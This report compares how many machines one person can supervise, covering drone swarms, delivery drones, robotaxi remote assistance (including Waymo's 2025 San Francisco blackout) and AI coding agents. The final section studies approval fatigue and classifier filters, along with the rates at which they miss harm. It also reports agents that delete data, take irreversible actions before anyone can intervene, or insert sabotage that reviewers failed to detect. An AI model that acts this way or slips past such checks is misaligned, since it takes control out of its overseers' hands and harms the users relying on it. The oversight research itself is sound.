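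Social pressure also raised workload. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. Vehicles often blocked one another after a mass launch. The commander usually let the vehicles resolve this autonomously, but intervened earlier while the visitors were watching. During the visit, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards, even though the team had by then added 30 simulated vehicles.

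The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. The results therefore could not show sharp rises in visual demand, although the job was highly visual. The microphone and noise meter also failed on some shifts. Stress probably pushed some estimates too high, since it raises the heart rate much as physical effort does. Workload estimates also do not measure how many problems a commander overlooked.

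The commander also had support staff. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, other staff replaced batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, another person set up the computer that passed on commands, and a researcher relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the same programme divided the work into five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander set objectives but did not direct the swarm personally. "One person, 100 robots" therefore describes who gave the orders at Fort Campbell, but keeping the robots working took many more people.

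### When the number of drones changes

The number of robots a supervisor oversees falls when some fail and rises when the supervisor takes over a colleague's aircraft. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies, with 34 participants in total, to test whether such changes affect people. Each participant watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

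In the study with 16 people, the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Participants tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. After a small increase, they tended to report the same or a lower workload. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

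The other 18 people saw changes of up to 16 drones. After changes of eight, accuracy fell when the number of drones rose and improved when it dropped, while the carry-over in workload disappeared. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change shocks people into a mental reset. However, they had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, and the differences shrank instead. They proposed the reset after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

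The participants only had to watch, and each clip lasted seven seconds. A real system would normally report a missing drone automatically. The drop in accuracy after a large increase is probably the most relevant result for a control room, since a handover of eight aircraft would create the same kind of jump. A team could reduce the jump by handing over a few aircraft at a time, provided none of them needs help immediately.

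### Why 1:100 and 1:3 are not comparable

A ratio of 1:100 in a swarm does not suggest that 1:3 with air taxis is an easy target. The people in these tests had different jobs:

| | Air taxis | Delivery drones | Military swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines per person | 3 | about 30 or 76 in flight | about 100 |
| Typical command | To one aircraft | Pause the whole system | A task for a group |
| Missions | Separate flights | Separate deliveries | Shared |
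| Loss of one machine | Could kill up to four passengers | Loses a parcel and endangers people below | Loses a robot costing about $750 to $3,900 |
| Contact with air traffic controllers | For every aircraft | None in the experiment | None |

Group commands do the most to increase fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, because one interaction directs many machines. For the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the team planned to launch 91 real vehicles with eight tasks, or about 11 vehicles per task. Counted by tasks, the commander's ratio was closer to 1:8. The advantage disappeared when commanders had to choose vehicles individually. One commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to tell real drones from simulated ones, because launching the wrong drone could have endangered the safety crew.

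Shared missions also make individual failures less urgent. At Fort Campbell, a drone with a low battery could automatically swap places with another, and the search continued. Air taxi passengers cannot change aircraft in the air, so a supervisor facing two simultaneous emergencies must handle both.

Talking to air traffic controllers limits how many aircraft one supervisor can handle, even when nothing is wrong. If each flight needs a 15-second exchange every two minutes, it takes up an eighth of the supervisor's time, so three flights would take up 38% and eight would take up all of it. If a different controller handles each of the three aircraft, a call about one has roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving while the supervisor is speaking for another. Two-thirds of the calls that clash would wait more than 5 seconds, a delay that controllers in earlier simulations mostly found unacceptable.

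The clash disappears if one controller handles all three aircraft, because a controller can speak to only one at a time. Knowing how many controllers each supervisor dealt with at once would therefore help in judging Wisk's trial. Adams also told the m:N meeting that communication requirements had changed workload and performance more than the number of drones had, across the operations compared there. If that holds for air taxis, sending routine instructions digitally could raise the workable ratio of aircraft to supervisors more than a better map would.

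### Delivery ratios and the rules

Real delivery fleets have fewer drones per pilot than these experiments might suggest. Wing's pilots supervised more drones in the simulation than in their normal work at the time, so 76 was a test condition, not an approved ratio. Hately told the m:N meeting that a typical operation in Europe has one pilot for four drones, and that some operators have reached 1:10 on flights beyond the pilot's line of sight.

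In Europe, the number of drones allowed per pilot depends on the operator's certificate and on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, in which the operator has to convince the regulator that the proposed flights are safe. The limit accounts for the workload that the authorities expect, including when something goes wrong. Hately also described a drone show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, a ratio of 1:300, or about 1:86 counting the four observers and project manager who worked with them. New Zealand has allowed at most three agricultural drones per pilot, according to a regulator at the same meeting.

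In the United States, Part 107, the rule for drones under 55 pounds, lets one person fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Companies that carry parcels commercially can instead operate under Part 135, which was written for small airlines, with exemptions from requirements that make no sense without a pilot on board. Tim Beglau of the FAA said in July 2025 that seven operators were making deliveries this way. Each has to show the agency how it sets up and maintains its control centre, so the United States has no single limit on delivery drones per supervisor either.

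Beglau said the FAA had studied how people and machines handle emergencies, how they share information and how closely a person must monitor each aircraft. The agency turned this research into a checklist for Part 108, a planned rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Part 108 would let qualified operators make such flights without separate waivers. Companies that now deliver under Part 135 would no longer have to renew their exemptions, although Beglau warned that some other operations could become harder.

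The rule is late. An executive order had called for a final version by around the start of February 2026, but in January the FAA reopened public comments on who has right of way and how drones should detect and avoid other aircraft, the task that gave the pilots at Oregon State the most trouble. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July, with a deadline of 7 December.

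Regulators at the m:N meeting also discussed how to keep the remaining human out of a "moral crumple zone", a position in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. They agreed that accountability would stay with the person who put the aircraft in the air and with the company. They also thought that people supervising highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to stay aware of what is happening, and that this need should influence the ratio of supervisors to aircraft.

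## Robotaxis: staffing ratios and the San Francisco blackout

Robotaxi companies already carry passengers on public streets with dozens of cars for each remote assistant. They can do this because most assistants respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them drive. This staffing ratio works only when few cars need a response at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many cars run by Waymo, the largest American operator, to need one at once.

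### How a Waymo car gets help

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the traffic cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter to Markey describe what happens next:

1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It may ask even if it could confidently drive on without an answer.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has qualified for that type of request.
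3. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back to a shared pool and waits for a request from another car.

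Waymo says its agents answer a car's request for advice in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps looking for its own solution while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it finds one before the agent replies. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If a car cannot continue even with advice, roadside staff drive it away.

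Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. A more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles crashes and calls with the police.

Waymo told Markey that its agents do not passively monitor cars to spot when they should intervene. So although there is one agent for every 43 cars, agents are not each watching 43 videos, and they are unlikely to notice a mistake that a car does not report. Zoox's position is less clear. It wrote that its remote staff monitor the fleet, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request.

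A slow answer matters more for some requests than for others. At the roadworks, the car may work out the lane closure by itself and drive on. For other requests, it waits for an agent to confirm that it may proceed, so a slow answer leaves it stopped in the road.

### Direct control at Tesla

Tesla's assistants also wait for requests, watching a queue, and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them. But they can do more once connected. According to Tesla's letter, they can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, unlock its doors and restart its systems. If nothing else works, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph.

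Tesla allows this so that an assistant can move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or the emergency services. Waymo's agents generally cannot move cars remotely. In March 2026, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described a shooting in Austin where a police officer had to drive a Waymo car out of the way.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, agents had used this tool only in training.

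Direct control takes much more of an assistant's time than answering a question. Driving a car 200 metres at 10 mph takes 45 seconds, plus the time needed to understand the scene, and the assistant can't help other cars meanwhile. If a shared failure stopped 60 cars and each needed three minutes of remote driving, one assistant would need three hours to move them all.

### The published ratios

In February 2026 Waymo reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo does not publish this ratio. It told Markey that such ratios were confidential, and two weeks after releasing both numbers it declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to its total operating fleet.

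Chinese companies advertise their ratios to investors. On its March 2026 earnings call, WeRide (2026) said it had increased the number of cars per remote assistant from 10 in 2024 to 40 by the end of 2025. Its chief executive, Tony Han, said this had made labour costs "marginal". The chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, said the higher ratio and cheaper hardware were the two main reasons the total cost of owning and running a car in China had fallen by about 38%.

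The figure of 40 applies to China. In May, WeRide (2026) told investors that its foreign operations were moving toward 1:40 but had not reached it. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish trade magazine, reported in March that the company had one operator for every three cars in Saudi Arabia.

Pony.ai, another Chinese company, had reached up to 20 cars per assistant in 2025 and expected to reach 30 by the end of that year. Elektroniktidningen still reported 20 cars per assistant in March 2026.

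| Company | Cars per assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 43 | Whole fleet divided by agents on duty, February 2026 |
| WeRide, China | 40 | Company figure, end of 2025 |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 | Trade press, March 2026 |
| Pony.ai | 20 | Trade press, March 2026 |

A large operator can save a lot of money by having each assistant cover 30 cars instead of 20. Pony.ai had 2,768 cars at the end of September 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. If all of them were running, it would need about 138 assistants on duty at 1:20 and 92 at 1:30. Covering one desk around the clock takes just over four people on 40-hour weeks, so the company would need nearly 200 fewer people at the higher ratio. Companies therefore have a strong reason to raise the ratio, but investors who hear it on an earnings call learn only about costs and not how long a stranded car waits.

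### What a ratio leaves out

Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 cars counts every car it owns, including those that are charging or parked. Its cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If a working car averages 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 cars are on the road at a time, or 23 per agent. At an average of 10 mph, there would be 34 per agent. More cars are on the road at busy times, though Waymo presumably schedules more agents then too.

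WeRide gave its ratio to investors without saying which cars it covers. The company had more than 800 robotaxis in China in March 2026, including some used for testing. If the ratio covers all of them, about 20 assistants would be enough.

Outsiders also can't tell how busy Waymo's agents are. The company provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per hour for each agent on duty. If each ride led to one 30-second request, an agent would be busy 28% of the time. With three such requests per ride, it would be 85%, close to the point where queues become very long. Both workloads are consistent with a ratio of 1:43.

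Waymo tracks requests for remote assistance by city and time of day and uses the figures to plan staffing. It refused to give them to Senator Edward J. Markey, and the other six companies he asked also refused to share theirs. Markey's office made this refusal the first finding of its report.

Waymo argued that publishing the figures would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, and that the raw number of requests is not very informative because most resolve themselves. May Mobility warned that comparisons could mislead because companies measure requests differently. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by a single number, but weaker objections to publishing how many requests an agent answered per hour and how long the slowest-served tenth of cars waited, since both describe the staff's workload however often the cars request help.

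Some companies offered partial information. Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen materially as its software has improved. Motional reported that help with unusual static obstacles had dropped from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, though the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Han told investors in May that robotaxis such as WeRide's and Waymo's travel more than a million kilometres between "critical interventions", which is a different measure from the number of requests. WeRide's cars in China averaged about 17 trips a day in early 2026, and its typical trip is about 5 km, so one assistant's 40 cars cover roughly 3,400 km a day with passengers. At one critical intervention per million kilometres, those cars would need one about every ten months, so the assistant's daily work must consist almost entirely of work other than critical interventions.

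Most ratios also leave out some of the people who keep the cars moving. Waymo's figure includes the Event Response Team, but not the staff who talk to passengers, answer the emergency services' hotline or retrieve stranded cars. If a company adds cars without adding these staff, the bottleneck can shift from remote assistance to retrieving stranded cars.

Work schedules also vary. Interiano wrote that Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Attention declines over a long watch, so the same number of vehicles per person could be reasonable on one schedule and too many on the other.

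### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's software can treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop. But during its early deployment, Waymo decided that cars should sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A car that asks stays where it is until somebody answers. This caused almost no trouble when the fleet was small and only an occasional signal was broken.

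On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's account of that day comes mainly from its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. In the filing, Waymo (2026) gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 p.m. | Some traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross these junctions without notable problems |
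| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and agents take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | The service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stays still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to drive it away.

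Each of these stops lasted two minutes or more, so together they total at least 53 hours. The true total could be far higher, but Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo cautions that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, since some cars were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. It also says it can't always tell whether an agent's help was needed. The 1,593 stops therefore can't all be counted as cases where the software couldn't work out how to proceed. But the count also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, even though a car that stops in a junction for 90 seconds also obstructs traffic.

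Waymo said in an earlier statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So the software could usually handle a dark junction, and many of the cars that waited might have crossed safely if they hadn't been required to ask first.

A worldwide pool of agents that is ample on a normal day could be too small for one city's blackout. Suppose 500 cars were in the affected area at once and each requested confirmation every three minutes (both figures are invented). They would send about 167 requests a minute. Seventy agents who take 30 seconds per request can answer only 140 a minute, even if they ignore every other city.

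### What the city saw

In its summary of a hearing that San Francisco's supervisors held on 2 March 2026, the county's transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo's cars needed manual retrieval at least 63 times. This agrees with the company's filing, since 4% of 1,593 is just under 64. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

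The same summary refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Each car made almost two such stops on average, and some may have made many more.

The backlog also delayed Waymo's answers on its hotline for the emergency services, which needed staff attention at the same time as the cars. City officials complained that the company took almost an hour to respond in one case. Police or firefighters moved at least two cars themselves, and Waymo agreed at the hearing that companies should not rely on emergency workers to move their cars.

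Waymo took six weeks to disclose how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that its representative declined to give the number at a regulatory conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. When Waymo disclosed the figure three weeks later, it said that doing so did not affect its claim that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports is confidential. Without that data, nobody outside the company can check how far above normal 1,593 stops in 11 hours was.

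### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo has made two main technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, which should make the response faster than in the blackout, when 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request confirmation less often. The company told the supervisors that it had also trained its hotline staff further and set up a form of triage for urgent problems.

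The second change will probably help most in another blackout, because it removes requests rather than answering them faster. But it also removes a human check. If the software makes an error at one in 1,000 dark junctions, it would make seven errors in a day of 7,000 crossings. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often agents caught such errors before, which Waymo has not published.

Marking a blackout won't help with other kinds of shared failure. An earthquake could damage roads, bring down mobile masts and cut the power together, and the cars would send remote staff many new requests. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" in a Reuters report that Insurance Journal published as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the same report, Missy Cummings, who ran the experiments on supervising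 several drones described earlier, said the federal government should require companies to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both want extra permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

At the March hearing, Waymo was asked when it would increase its capacity to respond faster, but did not say. More agents would help, but a company that staffed for its worst hour would pay most of them to sit idle the rest of the time. Zoox describes a cheaper option in its letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service if necessary. This works only if the company acts before requests for help start to queue, because a car that is already stuck is hard to take off the road.

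In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described a problem that extra staff might not solve. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are lined up, advice to the fourth is useless until the first has moved, so agents who treat each car separately may waste much of their effort. Based on what he had seen elsewhere in the industry, Smith also suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests make delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would. He was speculating about Waymo, but the company's later decision to introduce triage is consistent with his suspicion.

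Smith also objects that a car that waits for help in a live lane, where a human driver would not stop, has arguably not reached a minimal risk condition. Engineers class a car as highly automated only if it can reach that condition without human help, so in his view such a car may belong in a lower class. A ratio of 1:43 looks much riskier for that car, because it needs an agent within seconds.

### What crash statistics show

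Waymo's best evidence for its safety is its crash record. The company told Markey that in its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This record would be hard to explain if Waymo's staffing levels were causing many serious crashes.

Waymo's crash record mostly reflects its software. Waymo says that the car handles braking and evasive action itself, and that remote assistance is not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. Good software should therefore produce a low crash rate whether an agent has 20 cars or 60, so the rate can't show that a ratio of 1:43 leaves enough agents to answer requests for help.

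These statistics count crashes, so they also largely miss the harm from slow answers. They leave out the ambulance that lost 40 minutes, the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on an agent's wrong advice, a passenger stuck in a junction, and a fire engine that has to reverse.

A company's past safety record is also weak evidence about a ratio it has only just adopted. Waymo drives four million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. If it doubled the number of cars per agent, a month's driving would be too little to reveal a modest change in serious crashes because they are rare, and the miles driven under the old ratio would keep the overall crash rate low.

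A better test would compare agents' busy and quiet hours in the same city, and count long stops and blocked emergency vehicles as well as crashes. Waymo logs every interaction and could run this test. Data on how often an agent's advice contributed to a crash or near miss would also help. Motional told Markey that this had never happened in its service, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential.

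### Rules on remote staff

None of the main rules in California, Germany or the United Kingdom sets a maximum number of cars per remote assistant. The rules cover who the assistant is, what that person must be able to do and who is responsible.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to train the remote operators of driverless cars, and Nuro says the department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. In December 2025 the department was also drafting standards for remote drivers. From July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, requires companies to staff a telephone line for the emergency services and lets officials order robotaxis to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to pass the order to its cars, which would have been difficult during the blackout, when one response took nearly an hour.

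The Public Utilities Commission has asked companies whether it should set a standard for how fast support staff answer passengers. Waymo opposed a standard, arguing that staffing levels and response times will vary as its fleet grows and its cars need less help. It would rather describe its expected response times in its own safety plan. A fixed standard could become outdated, but a limit on waiting time would be more flexible than a limit on cars per person, because a company could choose any ratio that meets it.

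The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. The bill that Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced would cover latency as well as where assistants work, their qualifications and what companies must report. The reporting rules could matter most if they make companies disclose how often their cars send requests for help. Markey also asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices.

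Germany's 2021 draft law on technical supervisors passed the same year. The supervisor can switch the car off but does not have to watch it continuously, so one person may supervise several cars. If the connection to the supervisor fails, the car must reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when nobody on board is in charge, a company licensed as the operator must take general responsibility for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and has a permit scheme for earlier passenger services. Because operators must detect problems as well as answer requests, one that relies on its cars to report their own mistakes may have to show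 that they do so reliably.

After an accident involving Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China's regulators stopped approving additional self-driving cars, as Han told WeRide's investors in May 2026, while existing cars kept running. Such a freeze limits how many cars could fail together, however many people supervise them.

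## AI software agents: one person overseeing many

An AI software agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running programs or filling in web forms. Programmers use agents to write code, and office workers use them to gather information and place orders. A person can start several agents within a minute, and so often chooses how many to supervise.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

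Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an error in an online shop's invoices. The agent reads the code, changes three files, runs some tests and submits the result. The programmer can supervise this work in four ways, and can combine them:

| Method | If the programmer does nothing | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent waits | In the loop |
| Approve a type of action in advance | The agent takes those actions and waits before others | On the loop for the approved type, if the programmer is watching |
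| Review the finished work | The shop keeps its old code | In the loop for adopting the code |
| Interrupt a running task | The agent continues | On the loop |

A supervisor who reviews only the finished work has no control over what the agent does along the way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code it submits. In their survey of 203 developers, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

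### Approval prompts and fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, but when the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether the person rejects it. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

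This decline resembles the vigilance decrement. Anthropic did not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more reluctant to reject commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated filter, so it had an interest in the outcome.

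Many users avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules broad enough to let practically any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, not a significant difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This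 gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents.

These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that warnings about risk will not be enough to fix approval fatigue. Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines changed, less often approved four sensitive types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

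### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn is about 45 seconds.

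Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong, moving from in the loop to on the loop. The interruption rate does not show whether they step in at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

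Agents also stop to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But an agent, like a robotaxi, will not ask for help if it doesn't notice that it has misunderstood its situation.

Some interventions come too late or have no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures in how people and agents work together. In 60 of 695 cases, nobody could intervene in time, for example because the agent completed an important action without pausing for approval. In another 42, somebody recognised the problem, but trying to stop the agent or take over did not restore control.

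### Running several agents at once

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research about running agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. The most each had ever run at once was between three and eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The users sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what.

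A person cannot read everything that even one busy agent writes. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At the middle of both ranges, ten minutes of an agent's writing takes about 57 minutes to read. With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 57, the fan-out is 10/57 + 1, or about 1.2. Agents also spend time on other things, such as running tests, so the real fan-out may be higher. But anyone who keeps three agents writing steadily has to leave most of their output unread.

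Long and colleagues then tested a planning tool and dashboard with 16 people, who each had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for another six without it. With the tool, they ran an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.3 without it, and completed 5.7 tasks, compared with 4.2. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They did not have to review the code in either condition, so the experiment does not show whether the tool helps people check more work.

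Some developers expect far higher ratios. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, on a future stage in which "hundreds to thousands of agents run" while a person monitors them by exception. If that person divided an eight-hour day equally among 1,000 agents, each would get about 29 seconds.

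### How agents differ from vehicles

A software agent waiting for an answer does not block a road or use up a battery, so the person can often leave it until the next morning. Long queues of requests, which strand robotaxis, mostly just delay the agent's work. Many mistakes can also be undone, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

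Even at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be undone. A stranded car shows up on a map, but an agent that has applied the wrong tax rule reports that it has finished, just as it would if the work were correct. A supervisor who sees 20 agents marked "complete" can't tell whether any of them made this kind of mistake without checking the work itself.

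Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem with a web-browsing agent. In one task, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

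The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

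Copies of one model can also make the same mistake. If an agent misreads an ambiguous company policy, 20 copies with the same instructions may well misread it the same way, and the supervisor could take their agreement as confirmation. Robotaxis in one fleet also share software and can all request help at once, but agents that share a misunderstanding may not ask for any.

### Reviewing finished work

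Software companies usually have a second person check code before adopting it. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague comments on it, approves it or rejects it. AI agents have made pull requests much quicker to produce, but people don't review them much faster.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI. The company reached the goal after ten months, while its review process changed considerably:

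| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew about ninefold.

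The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The decline does not show that human review remained as good as before, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole or confusing code can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

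Several explanations fit the steady share. AI reviewers and automated tests may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. The new faults may not have surfaced yet. Planting known errors in a sample of pull requests would help distinguish these explanations. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so other firms may get different results.

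Other evidence suggests that reviewers cannot keep up. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agents' code. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and receiving fewer human review comments per line.

Reviewers have also done badly in studies that gave them faulty work to check. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another study, in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In interviews and observations with 12 users,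 *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their own lapses in oversight.

### Filtering with other AI systems

Companies increasingly use a second AI system to decide which actions or pieces of work a person needs to see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the filter that has replaced most approval prompts:

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing the project's own code, go ahead without a check.
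2. A fast classifier checks everything else and blocks an action if in doubt.
3. A slower check, which reasons about the case, reconsiders each blocked action.
4. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

The slower check makes the filter less disruptive but less strict. Among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. Among 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

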